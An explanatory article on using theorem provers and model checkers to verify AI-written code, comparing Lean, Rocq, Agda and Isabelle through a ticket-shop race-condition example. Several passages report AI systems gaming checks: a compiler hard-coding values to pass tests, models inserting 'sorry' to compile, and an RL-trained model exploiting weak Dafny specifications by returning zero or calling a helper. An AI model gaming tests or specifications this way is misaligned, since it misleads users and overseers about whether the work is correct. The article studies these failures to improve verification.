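# Interactive Theorem Provers, Model Checkers and Alloy for Assuring AI-Generated Software

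## What these tools check and why AI-generated code raises the question

Formal verification uses a computer to show that a system has a stated property, either by checking a mathematical proof or by searching exhaustively for a violation. Engineers have used it for decades on processors, railway signalling and cryptographic code, where a fault could do enough harm to justify the work of ruling it out. The tools fall into two main families. Interactive theorem provers, such as Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle, check proofs that cover every case. Model checkers and modelling languages, such as TLA+ and Alloy, search a simplified description of a system for a case that fails. Most ordinary software was built without either because they took too much labour. AI is a reason to reconsider them, partly because it may do some of that labour and partly because it now writes more code than people can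 read.

### Code arrives faster than people can check it

GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, reports record activity in its yearly *Octoverse* (2026) as developers build with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Programmers and agents propose changes on the site through pull requests, which somebody normally reviews before the changes join the project. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Nobody has measured the share of code that AI writes across the whole industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New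 Code* (2026).

Much of this extra code stalls before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched those who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The economists attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate that AI output substitutes so poorly for human effort that even unlimited code would bring only a limited gain in finished software. They had no direct measure of the software's quality.

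Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found the same bottleneck inside companies. Their data cover more than 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). After adopting agents, the firms produced 30% more lines of code but showed no statistically significant change in completed features. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. The average time to review and merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

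One response is to remove people from code review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply, and that human review becomes a formality as the queue grows. Firms have only partly made this change. Infobae reported that 80% of those in the Harvard data used some AI review by March 2026, but agents wrote just 23% of the review comments. Faster review would clear the queue, but it would still rely on reading and judging code, and careful readers miss things. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of Heartbleed in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. A single programmer introduced this flaw into the encryption library OpenSSL, where it survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users.

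AI-written code often contains security flaws. The security company Veracode (2026) gave 18 models programming tasks in four languages and checked the code for four common weaknesses. Nearly all the code was syntactically valid, but 38% of it failed the security test. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, failed 27% of the time. Models passed 84% of the tasks on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field, but only 13% of those on log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's records. Veracode attributes the low score on log injection to the need to follow data through several functions.

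These numbers call for some caution, partly because Veracode sells code scanning. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) describes a method that gives the tasks to raw models without security instructions, agent tooling or human review. The failure rate therefore describes first drafts, and careful teams probably ship better code. The four weaknesses also leave out whole classes of error, including timing errors, which several of the tools below are especially good at finding.

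### What testing leaves out

The usual defence is testing, which checks only a sample of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A computer running a billion tests a second would need roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all, so programmers pick a few inputs they expect to matter. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that if the developer and the language model both miss the same awkward case, such as an empty list or a number too large to store, every test passes even though the program is still broken.

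Property-based testing leaves fewer inputs unchecked. The programmer writes a general rule, for instance that a sorting function must return its list in ascending order, and a tool tests the rule on thousands of random inputs. This is often very effective, but it checks only the inputs the tool happens to generate.

AI brings a further difficulty, because a system that can see the tests can fit its code to them. Anthropic used parallel agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler, which de Moura says hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He grants that property-based testing would likely catch this, but he worries that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy, whereas a proof covers all inputs by construction. That seems right, though a proof establishes only the property somebody wrote down.

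### A ticket shop that sells one seat twice

Suppose an AI agent writes the code for a ticket shop. The code stores the number of seats as `capacity` and the number of tickets sold so far as `sold`. Each client checks that `sold` is less than `capacity` and then, in a separate step, adds 1 to `sold`. The required property is that `sold` never exceeds `capacity`.

The code looks fine to someone who reads it with one client in mind, and it works when clients come one at a time. With one seat and two clients, A and B, it fails in four steps:

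1. A checks. `sold` is 0 and `capacity` is 1, so A may buy.
2. B checks. `sold` is still 0, so B may buy too.
3. A sells, and `sold` becomes 1.
4. B sells, and `sold` becomes 2.

Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on whose step comes first. Two clients with two steps each can interleave in six orders, four of which oversell the seat. A tester could easily miss all four. The gap between check and sale may last only a few milliseconds, and a test that runs one client to the end before starting the next tries only the two safe orders.

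A lock that at most one client can hold at a time fixes this. A client can check only while the lock is free, and if it finds a seat, it takes the lock in the same step. It releases the lock in the same step as the sale. After A finds the seat, B cannot check until A has bought it. By then `sold` is 1, so B gets a refusal.

### The basic terms

A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. The shop's specification is the formula `sold ≤ capacity`, which must hold at every moment. Specifications of real software can be almost as short. De Moura reports an experiment by Kim Morrison, at the organisation that develops Lean, in which the AI model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any input under 1,024<sup>3</sup> bytes (about a gigabyte).

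A *model* is a simplified formal description of a system's states and the steps between them. The shop's model contains `sold`, `capacity`, the lock and a record of how far each client has got. It leaves out payments, web pages and the network. Choosing what to leave out takes judgement. A model that merged the check and the sale into one step would have no race, so checking it would not find this bug.

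A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens, such as overselling. A *liveness property* is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as every client who asks for a seat getting a ticket or a refusal. A program can have one without the other. If a client crashes while holding the lock, the repaired shop still never oversells, but it violates the liveness property because it can no longer serve anyone.

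An *invariant* is a property that holds in every reachable state, meaning every state the system can get into from its starting point. `sold ≤ capacity` is an invariant of the repaired shop but not of the original. A *counterexample* is a concrete state or sequence of steps in which a property fails. The four steps above are a counterexample for the original shop.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a verification result to hold for the running software. For the shop, this includes the checking tool, the compiler, the match between the model and the real code, and the lock. If the company later runs the shop on two servers, each with its own lock but both updating the same `sold`, the race returns even though the proof about the one-lock model is still valid.

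### Proof, search and the solvers between them

An *interactive theorem prover*, also called a proof assistant, is a program in which a person or an AI builds a proof step by step and the machine checks each step. The user states the property as a theorem, then issues *tactics*, which are commands that reduce the current goal to simpler ones. One tactic might split a claim about everything the shop can do into a claim about checking and a claim about selling. Once no goals remain, a small part of the prover called the *kernel* checks the finished proof. De Moura wants this kernel to be a few thousand lines long, so that people can audit all of it and need not trust the AI that found the proof. A proof about the repaired shop can cover any number of seats and clients at once, but finding it requires an *inductive invariant*, an invariant that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

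A *model checker* is a program that explores the reachable states of a model and reports any that break a property. The simplest design begins at the starting state, works out every state one step away, then every state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new states. For the original shop with one seat and two clients, it finds and prints the four-step failure. TLA+, a language designed by Leslie Lamport, describes a system as states and steps, and its users usually check their models with a program called TLC. Alloy, developed by Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT, describes a system as objects and the relations between them. Its analyser looks for counterexamples within a *scope*, a limit on the number of objects or steps in the search. In either language, the user can get an answer without writing a proof. But a clean result for two clients does not show what happens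 with two hundred, and larger searches run into *state explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of states as a model gains variables or components.

*Solver-based verifiers* such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK sit between the two families. The programmer annotates code with conditions that must hold before a function runs and those it guarantees afterwards. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an *SMT solver*, a program that automatically decides whether a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. Each formula describes a way for the code to break an annotation, so if the solver establishes that no values satisfy it, the annotation holds for every input. The programmer writes far less proof by hand. De Moura objects to this approach for AI, arguing that a bare pass or fail gives the AI nothing to learn from and that proofs often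 break when the solver is updated. He has his own prover to promote, but brittleness is a real problem for anyone who must keep proofs working for years.

Some tools combine the methods. Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore built Veil, a verifier for distributed protocols, on top of Lean. Veil produces a counterexample when a property fails and a full proof when it holds.

### Where the camps disagree

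To use any of these tools, somebody must first write down what the program should do. Cade Metz, who reported for The New York Times on startups that use Lean to verify software, notes that verified applications may still behave unexpectedly because designers cannot anticipate everything users will do. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, said in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, the specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. De Moura thinks a specification is easier to write than an optimised program, since a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. The two sides may have different software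 in mind. A compression library has an obvious standard of correctness, whereas a social network mostly doesn't, although somebody could specify parts of it exactly, such as its permission checks.

Advocates of the different tools also disagree about how well AI systems can use each one, whether a result carries over to the code that actually runs, whether a search of small cases is enough, how far to trust the checker when an AI produces the proofs, and what evidence a regulator should accept.

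## The case for interactive theorem provers

Advocates consider interactive theorem provers the natural way to check AI-generated software, because an AI can write the proof as well as the code, and nobody has to trust the AI.

### From a theorem to a checked proof

In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) work through a small access-control example. A program called `authorize` reads a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny". If the list is empty or starts with "deny", the program returns "deny". If the list starts with "allow", the program moves on to the rest of the list. The theorem is that the program returns "deny" for any list that contains a "deny".

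The user writes this theorem next to the program, in the same language, and Lean displays it as the first goal. The proof takes three steps:

1. The tactic `induction` splits the goal in two, according to what comes before the "deny". In one new goal, nothing does. In the other, at least one entry does, and the user may assume that the theorem already holds for the list without its first entry.
2. The tactic `rfl` closes the goal with nothing before the "deny" by running the program, which returns "deny" at once.
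3. The tactic `cases` splits the remaining goal by its first entry. If that entry is "deny", the program returns "deny" immediately. If it is "allow", the program moves on to the rest of the list, where the theorem holds by assumption. A simplifying tactic, `simp`, closes both cases.

No goals remain, and the proof covers lists of every length in a few short lines. The tactics also produce a *proof term*, which records every step of the argument explicitly. Lean treats a theorem as a type, like "whole number", and a proof as a value of that type. The kernel checks that the proof term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't put text where a number belongs. Other provers use different logics but follow the same broad routine of goals, tactics and a final check.

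### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the theorem and the proof term, not on who or what found the proof. An AI can therefore make thousands of bad attempts and waste only computing time. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) puts the size of a proof checker at 300 lines of Python. Lean's main kernel is larger, at about 8,000 lines of C++ by Freer and Subramanian's count, but a determined person could still read it.

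All this assumes that the kernel is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Kernels occasionally have faults, including one that Lean (2026) fixed in July. Users also have to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets them write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Freer and Subramanian warn that a language model may insert `sorry` just to get its code to compile. A single command lists every assumption behind a theorem, including any use of `sorry`.

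### The ticket shop with any number of clients

The user first tries `sold ≤ capacity` itself as the inductive invariant. At the start `sold` is 0, so the property holds. A check leaves `sold` unchanged. The sale is harder. For the original shop, without the lock, the prover would display something like this:

```
h : sold ≤ capacity
⊢ sold + 1 ≤ capacity
```

The first line is what the user may assume, and the second is the goal. No tactic can close the goal, because when `sold` equals `capacity`, the assumption is true and the goal is false. The original code can reach that state just before B's sale.

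Adding the lock makes the code correct, but the proof still gets stuck in the same place, because the sale step produces the same goal from the same assumption. That assumption, `sold ≤ capacity`, allows a full shop in which a client has checked and is about to buy. The locked shop never reaches that state, but the proof has to cover every state that satisfies the assumption, reachable or not.

The way forward is to prove something stronger. Suppose the user adds that whenever a client has checked but not yet bought, `sold < capacity`. The stuck goal now closes, because for whole numbers `sold < capacity` gives `sold + 1 ≤ capacity`. But another goal sticks. If two clients have checked and one buys the last seat, the other is left in a full shop, which breaks the new condition. The invariant must therefore mention the lock:

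> `sold ≤ capacity`, and if a client has checked but not yet bought, that client holds the lock and `sold < capacity`.

This version is inductive:

- At the start, `sold` is 0 and no client has checked, so the invariant holds.
- A client that checks and finds a seat does so while the lock is free and `sold < capacity`. It takes the lock and leaves `sold` alone, so the condition holds for this client. No other client can be between its check and its purchase, because that client would already hold the lock.
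- A client that checks and finds no seat changes nothing.
- A client that buys has already checked, so `sold < capacity` before the sale and `sold + 1 ≤ capacity` follows. The client then releases the lock. No other client is waiting to buy, since only one can hold the lock, so the condition on waiting clients holds too.

Nothing in this argument depends on the number of clients or seats. It covers two clients and two million equally well.

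### What a stuck goal means

The proofs for the broken shop and the repaired shop got stuck on the same goal, so you cannot tell from a stuck goal alone whether the code is wrong or the invariant is too weak. An invariant can hold in every run of a program and still be too weak to prove the program correct. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard format for verification tasks, explicitly allows for this.

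Even a tiny protocol's invariant can need a lot of strengthening before it is inductive. In *How to Write Inductive Invariants*, Widder and Moreira study a protocol that forwards a message to every process even if some processes crash. They want to prove that no process delivers a message that nobody sent. They use Quint, a specification language whose checker tests whether an invariant is inductive. When they tried the property alone, the checker produced an impossible state in which a process had sent a message before it started sending. They ruled that out, got another impossible state, and had to add four facts in all before the proof succeeded. They think the effort is worthwhile because each failure forces designers to spell out something they had taken for granted.

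When a proof goal is stuck, an AI agent has to decide what to change. It might rewrite code that was already correct, or hunt for a stronger invariant that doesn't exist. No invariant can prove the original ticket shop safe, because a real sequence of steps oversells the seat. A sensible test is to look for a run from the starting state to the troublesome one. Lean's page on the protocol verifier *Veil* describes a similar workflow, in which users test a model with model checking, use counterexamples to find an inductive invariant, and then prove it. *ExVerus* (2026) gives a language model the counterexamples and asks it to strengthen weak invariants, but forbids it to change the code or the specification. The ban is important because the model could otherwise get rid of the stuck goal by deleting a requirement.

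### Why advocates expect AI to make proof practical

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) uses seL4, the core of an operating system, to show how much work it takes to write proofs by hand. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle to verify 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of that much work.

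Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects AI to take over most of this work. Language models often produce nonsense, but in a proof this does little harm because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann predicts that formal verification will go mainstream and that people will stop reading AI-generated code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. The hard part would then be defining the right specification, which Kleppmann considers far easier than writing a proof by hand.

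There is some evidence that AI reduces the work of verification. Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, in Lean. (A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data.) The work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, according to a talk by Lean's developers. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Nobody repeated the project without AI, so the time saved is a guess, though it is probably large. Interactive theorem proving is still some way from mainstream. According to the same talk, just over 9,000 GitHub repositories depend on Lean.

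Tegmark has a more ambitious goal. He wants society to use the most powerful neural networks for what he calls *vericoding* instead of deploying them directly. In vericoding, a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. He argues that if a scientist invented an algorithm for flying a rocket, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls. The plan depends on how much of its knowledge a network can turn into verified code. Tegmark conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, but he gives no evidence, and some skills, such as recognising faces, would be hard to specify formally.

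De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) argues for provers over the alternatives. In one example, an AI rewrites a library for encrypted web connections. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on the secret key, so an attacker who times the program can learn something about the key. A proof that the running time is independent of the key covers all inputs and would fail on this code. De Moura adds that the prover would need a way to reason about timing, which an ordinary proof about outputs leaves out.

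He also wants code and proofs in one language, so that no translation between them can introduce a mismatch. He wants the AI to get the current goal and the available facts after every tactic, so that it can identify which step went wrong. Such feedback seems to help. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, compared two ways of using the same model on a small set of Lean tasks. Simply asking the model to repair its failed attempts solved 46.2% of them. Splitting each proof into smaller goals and using Lean's feedback to revise it solved 69.2%.

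De Moura goes too far, though, when he says that solver-based verifiers give an AI "nothing to learn from". Dafny reports which condition failed, and Tan found that training a small model to use these reports over several attempts raised its pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. In the vericoding results that Tegmark presented in November 2025, AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then, and the tasks may not have been equally hard. Still, if Lean's richer feedback gave AI a decisive advantage, one would expect the success rate in Lean to have been higher.

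### Whether a proof can be gamed

De Moura also writes in his essay that, unlike a test suite, "a proof cannot be gamed". He is right if the theorem is fixed and the kernel is sound, but an AI can exploit a theorem that requires too little of the software.

Tan's thesis describes training a model on programming tasks with fixed Dafny specifications and rewarding it when Dafny verified its code. The average reward on held-out tasks, which included a little partial credit, rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the solutions exploited flaws in the specifications. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the model's code always returned zero. Another contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's code called it. The model had written both the code and the proof, and Dafny correctly accepted both because the code met the specifications. Tan inspected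 only five tasks closely, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from such solutions. After Tan filtered out weak and unfaithful specifications and trained again, the best score was 24.7%, although the remaining tasks were also harder.

The problem can be worse when the AI also writes the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran an existing method in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny program as an intermediate step towards a Python one. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one popular set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had specifications that placed no requirement on their results. For those programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would terminate. The example in the model's prompt had no such requirement either, so the model wasn't cheating by leaving it out. Even so, reporting that 99%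 of the programs were verified would badly mislead a buyer.

Lean does not prevent this, as the `authorize` program shows. Freer and Subramanian present the program as toy code. It reads a list until it reaches a "deny" or the end, and returns "deny" in both cases, so it refuses every request. The proof of the theorem is valid, but the program is useless. A second theorem, that a non-empty list containing only "allow" produces "allow", would have exposed the problem.

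De Moura warns in his slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that agents trained by reinforcement learning "will exploit every shortcut". For proofs from a possibly malicious source, Lean's manual recommends comparator, a tool that checks the submission against a theorem somebody wrote beforehand in a trusted environment. This stops an AI from quietly changing the theorem, but it doesn't help if the trusted theorem is too weak.

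### Whether verified components compose

De Moura also makes a strong claim about large systems. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together, but he argues that if each is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction".

This has a sound theoretical basis. *FM-Agent* (2026), which uses language models to reason about large systems, explains it with *Hoare triples*. The triple {P} C {Q} means that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards. For example, {x > 0} y := x + 1 {y > 1} is valid. If the next piece of code requires y > 1 and guarantees a further property R, then running the two pieces in sequence when x > 0 guarantees R, and neither piece has to be re-examined. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves a similar result for separately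 verified modules, provided they respect agreed interfaces.

A reader in the Lobsters discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* objected that the parts of a system can each satisfy their own specification but together violate a property of the whole, and that this is one of the most common ways for formally verified code to fail in production. The reader gave no figures, but pointed to Pamela Zave, who studied such failures in telephone systems at AT&T. In one example from *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings, because Do Not Disturb doesn't apply to forwarded calls.

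*Feature Interaction Bugs* describes a case from a large technology product. The site refused to register throwaway email addresses, because spammers used them. It let users change their address later, on the assumption that they had already confirmed a real one, and it let them request another confirmation email. Each feature worked as intended, but together they let a spammer register with a real address, switch to a throwaway one before confirming, request a new email and confirm the throwaway address. A model checker finds the bug immediately, but only once somebody has written down the site-wide rule that nobody ever confirms a throwaway address.

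Another commenter on Lobsters wondered whether de Moura's "shared specification" meant a global one of this kind. Even a shared global property may not be enough. Suppose the ticket company adds a telephone desk, which checks for a seat and sells it in a single step without using the lock. Neither the desk nor the locked web shop oversells on its own, so each can have a valid proof of `sold ≤ capacity`. But if both are running with one seat left, a web client can check and take the lock, the desk can sell the seat, and the web client can then buy the same seat.

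The two components needed to share the stronger invariant, including the condition that `sold < capacity` while a client waits to buy. The desk's sale can break that condition, so the desk's proof would have failed and exposed the problem. In general, a shared specification has to state the property of the whole system and cover everything that more than one component can change. It also has to record what each component relies on between its own steps, which every other component must preserve. Descriptions of single operations often omit these requirements. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which has an AI assemble specifications for data systems from a library of reviewed parts, therefore specifies separately what each operation does and which histories of operations are allowed. It cautions that specifications drafted by a language model do not automatically compose safely.

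With a specification this complete, de Moura's claim holds, and engineers can verify the components separately. But whoever writes the specification has to think about the whole system, and may have to revise it whenever engineers add a component. Sometimes they must also make a choice that no proof can settle. Zave asks what should happen when Alice forwards her calls to Bob and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, they should ring in Bob's office instead.

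## How Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle differ

The argument for letting an untrusted AI write proofs applies to all four provers, although most of the evidence so far comes from Lean. Lean is the youngest, begun in 2013. Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) date from the 1980s. Agda comes from Chalmers University in Sweden and is as much a programming language as a prover.

| | Lean | Rocq | Agda | Isabelle/HOL |
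|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Dependent type theory | Dependent type theory | Dependent type theory | Higher-order logic |
| What accepts a proof | Kernel checks a proof term | Kernel checks a proof term | Type checker checks a program | Protected theorem type |
| Main automation | `grind` | Programmable tactics, CoqHammer | Little | Sledgehammer |
| Usual way to get running code | Native compiler | Translation to OCaml | Translation to Haskell | Translation to several languages, or proofs about existing C |
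| Best-known use | Mathlib, a mathematics library | CompCert, a C compiler | Rules of the Cardano blockchain | seL4, an operating-system core |

### One fact in two logics

In the ticket shop, selling a ticket while a seat is left never pushes `sold` above `capacity`. *Dependent type theory* allows a type to mention a value, so a programmer can put this fact into the type of the selling function. In Lean, the function's first line would be:

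```
def sell (sold capacity : Nat) (h : sold < capacity) : {n : Nat // n ≤ capacity}
```

The function `sell` takes two whole numbers and a proof, `h`, that a seat is left. It returns a number no larger than `capacity`. Code that calls `sell` without the proof does not compile.

*Higher-order logic* has simpler types, which cannot mention values, but its formulas can make claims about functions and properties as well as about ordinary objects. In Isabelle/HOL, `sell` would be a plain function from numbers to numbers, with the fact as a separate theorem:

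```
lemma "sold < capacity ⟹ sell sold ≤ capacity"
```

Nothing here stops other code from calling `sell` in a full shop. The theorem just says nothing about that case.

The dependent form is attractive when an AI writes many pieces of code that call the same function, since none of them can skip the check. However, a list of length `m + n` and a list of length `n + m` can have different types, and converting one into the other requires a proof. Lean and Rocq users therefore often also write plain functions with separate theorems, as with the zlib theorem. Lean's website shows a binary search that uses both forms. Its types guarantee that every array lookup is in bounds, and a separate theorem states that if the search finds nothing, the value is absent.

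The choice of logic seems to matter less than the choice of library. In *ITPEval*, Wu, George and Anandkumar (2026) asked five language models to translate theorems and proofs between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light, another prover for higher-order logic. Translating between two provers with the same logic was only slightly easier than translating between provers with different logics. The best model translated 29.7% of the self-contained proof files, but only 5.2% of those from real libraries.

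### How each prover accepts a proof

Lean and Rocq build a complete proof term and pass it to the kernel. In de Moura's example, a number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of the value k = 1 and a check that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Lean rejects a proof that uses k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. Users can save a proof term and give it to a different checker. Lean's developers list four kernels, written in three programming languages, and point out that a disagreement between two of them would expose a bug that neither would catch alone.

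Isabelle follows a design from LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s. A theorem is a value of a protected type that only the kernel's functions can create, and each of these functions applies a rule of the logic. For example, one takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic or an AI can search for a proof by any method, but it can produce a theorem only by calling these functions. Isabelle therefore doesn't need to keep a proof term, which saves memory, but an outside checker has nothing to inspect unless the user tells Isabelle to record the proof term.

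In Agda, the user normally writes the proof directly as a program and leaves holes in it. A proof that a sale is safe might start like this, where `suc sold` means `sold + 1`:

```
safe : ∀ {sold capacity} → sold < capacity → suc sold ≤ capacity
safe h = ?
```

Agda turns the question mark into a hole and displays the type the missing piece must have and the type of `h`. Agda's standard library defines `sold < capacity` to mean `suc sold ≤ capacity`, so the user can fill the hole with `h` to finish the proof. In a longer proof, the user splits the problem into cases and gets a smaller hole for each. The type checker then accepts or rejects the whole program. Agda has no separate small kernel, so its users have to trust more code than Lean or Rocq users do. This is a disadvantage if an AI makes thousands of attempts, because any of them might trigger a bug in that code.

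### How much the prover finds by itself

Isabelle's best-known automation is Sledgehammer, which hands a goal to outside provers:

1. It picks out facts from the library that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates the goal and those facts into the simpler logics that automatic provers and SMT solvers understand.
3. It runs several of these programs at once.
4. If one succeeds, Isabelle uses the facts that the program needed to rebuild the proof with its own tactics.

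Isabelle reconstructs and checks the proofs that outside provers find, so a bug in one of those provers cannot produce a false theorem. CoqHammer does much the same for Rocq. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) put its success rate at roughly 40% of Rocq's standard library, but they consider such tools, known as hammers, a poor fit for proofs about concurrent programs that share memory.

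Lean's `grind` works in Lean's own logic, without translation. It keeps a shared list of known facts, merges terms it finds equal, and lets several specialised procedures, such as one for whole-number arithmetic, add to the list. It produces an ordinary proof term. Rocq also has arithmetic tactics, and its users usually write more tactics to suit each project. Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, ran a bundle of Rocq's automatic tactics on 244 school competition problems, with no AI involved, and solved 21% of them. Agda has some proof search, but users write most proofs by hand.

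Arnaud Spiwack, an engineer at the software consultancy Tweag, had an AI write a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true) and prove it correct in Rocq. He concluded that this kind of automation is still useful when an AI writes the proofs. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) estimates that generating the proofs cost about a hundred times as much as generating the program, and reports that the work often used up a week's AI allowance in under two days. A tactic that closes a goal in one step reduces that cost because the agent doesn't have to generate many steps itself.

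Speed matters for the same reason. Iris is a Rocq framework for verifying concurrent programs that share memory. De Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in Lean and timed both versions in *Iris in Lean*. Verifying a program with 100 function calls took 1.06 seconds in Lean and 11.2 seconds in Rocq, and the gap grew with the size of the program. The test programs were artificial, and the team can only guess at the cause. Lean's developers say that generating proof obligations for large programs has not scaled well in Lean or Rocq, and they are building a new framework to fix this.

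### CompCert, seL4 and the route to running code

A programmer can write a program in the prover and export it, or write it in an ordinary programming language and import it into the prover. CompCert is the best-known example of the first approach, and seL4 of the second. People wrote and verified both without AI.

CompCert compiles a large subset of C to assembly code. Xavier Leroy's team programmed most of it in Rocq and proved it correct there. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the theorem for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B that is not an error:

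> Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B

Here S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B, including all its input and output. So if the compiler succeeds and the source program never goes wrong, the compiled program behaves the same way. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reported failure would also satisfy this theorem, so ordinary testing is still needed to show that CompCert is useful. The proof in that paper did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. The project had taken 50,000 lines of Rocq and 4 person-years by 2011 (Leroy's slides *Verifying a compiler*), and about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years by 2018 (the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*).

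The seL4 team wrote the kernel in C, read the program into Isabelle, and proved, using an intermediate version, that it does only what a more abstract specification allows. Kleppmann's ratio of 23 lines of proof to each line of C counts 1,200 lines of startup code that the team, Trustworthy Systems, did not verify. Without those lines, the ratio is about 27 to 1. The proof took 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected a proof for a similar kernel to take only 6. Design and programming brought the total to about 25 person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe maintaining the proof for almost a decade as the kernel changed.

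Agda has less of a record in industry. Input Output, a developer of the Cardano blockchain, maintains a formal specification of the blockchain's ledger rules in Agda. Its engineers translate the specification into Haskell and use the result to test the production software. This testing is useful, but it does not prove the production code correct.

For AI-written software, translating code from an ordinary language into the prover is probably the more important route, since most people who ask an AI for a program want it in a language such as Rust or C. Aeneas now does this for Lean by translating safe Rust. Microsoft uses it to verify SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, while rewriting the library in Rust. Both routes add a translator to the trusted base.

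### Why AI work has gathered on Lean

The usual explanation for Lean's lead is data, though size alone can't explain it, because Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs is also large. Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems in a single library with consistent conventions, and de Moura calls it the dataset that every AI mathematics system trains on. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) also credits Lean's large corpus and its active community.

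Lean also benefits from its tooling. Its developers wrote most of Lean in Lean, so users can inspect and extend it without learning another language. This let the Iris port treat unfinished goals as ordinary data, whereas the Rocq version relies on intricate tactic scripts. Lean's users also keep its AI interfaces working. Rocq has several AI provers, but they tend to go out of date. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) compared its agent for Rocq with earlier ones, one of which had to be ported to a current version of Rocq. Another, COPRA, failed on every task.

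Lean's success then attracted more work. De Moura lists three AI systems that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs in 2024 and 2025, all using Lean. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom's classification of finite simple groups are also in Lean. AI companies now have a reason to train their models on Lean in particular. Viennot and colleagues chose Rocq for their experiments partly because they could not rule out that models had already been trained on Lean's tools and published Lean answers. The AI that designed their Rocq interface proposed hints for "Lean-isms", presumably because models kept using Lean conventions in Rocq.

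Nearly all of this concerns mathematics. A model trained on Mathlib has learned from a lot of algebra but perhaps from few proofs about locks, memory or network messages.

### No fair comparison yet

No study seems to have run the same AI system on the same program-verification tasks in all four provers, though a few come close.

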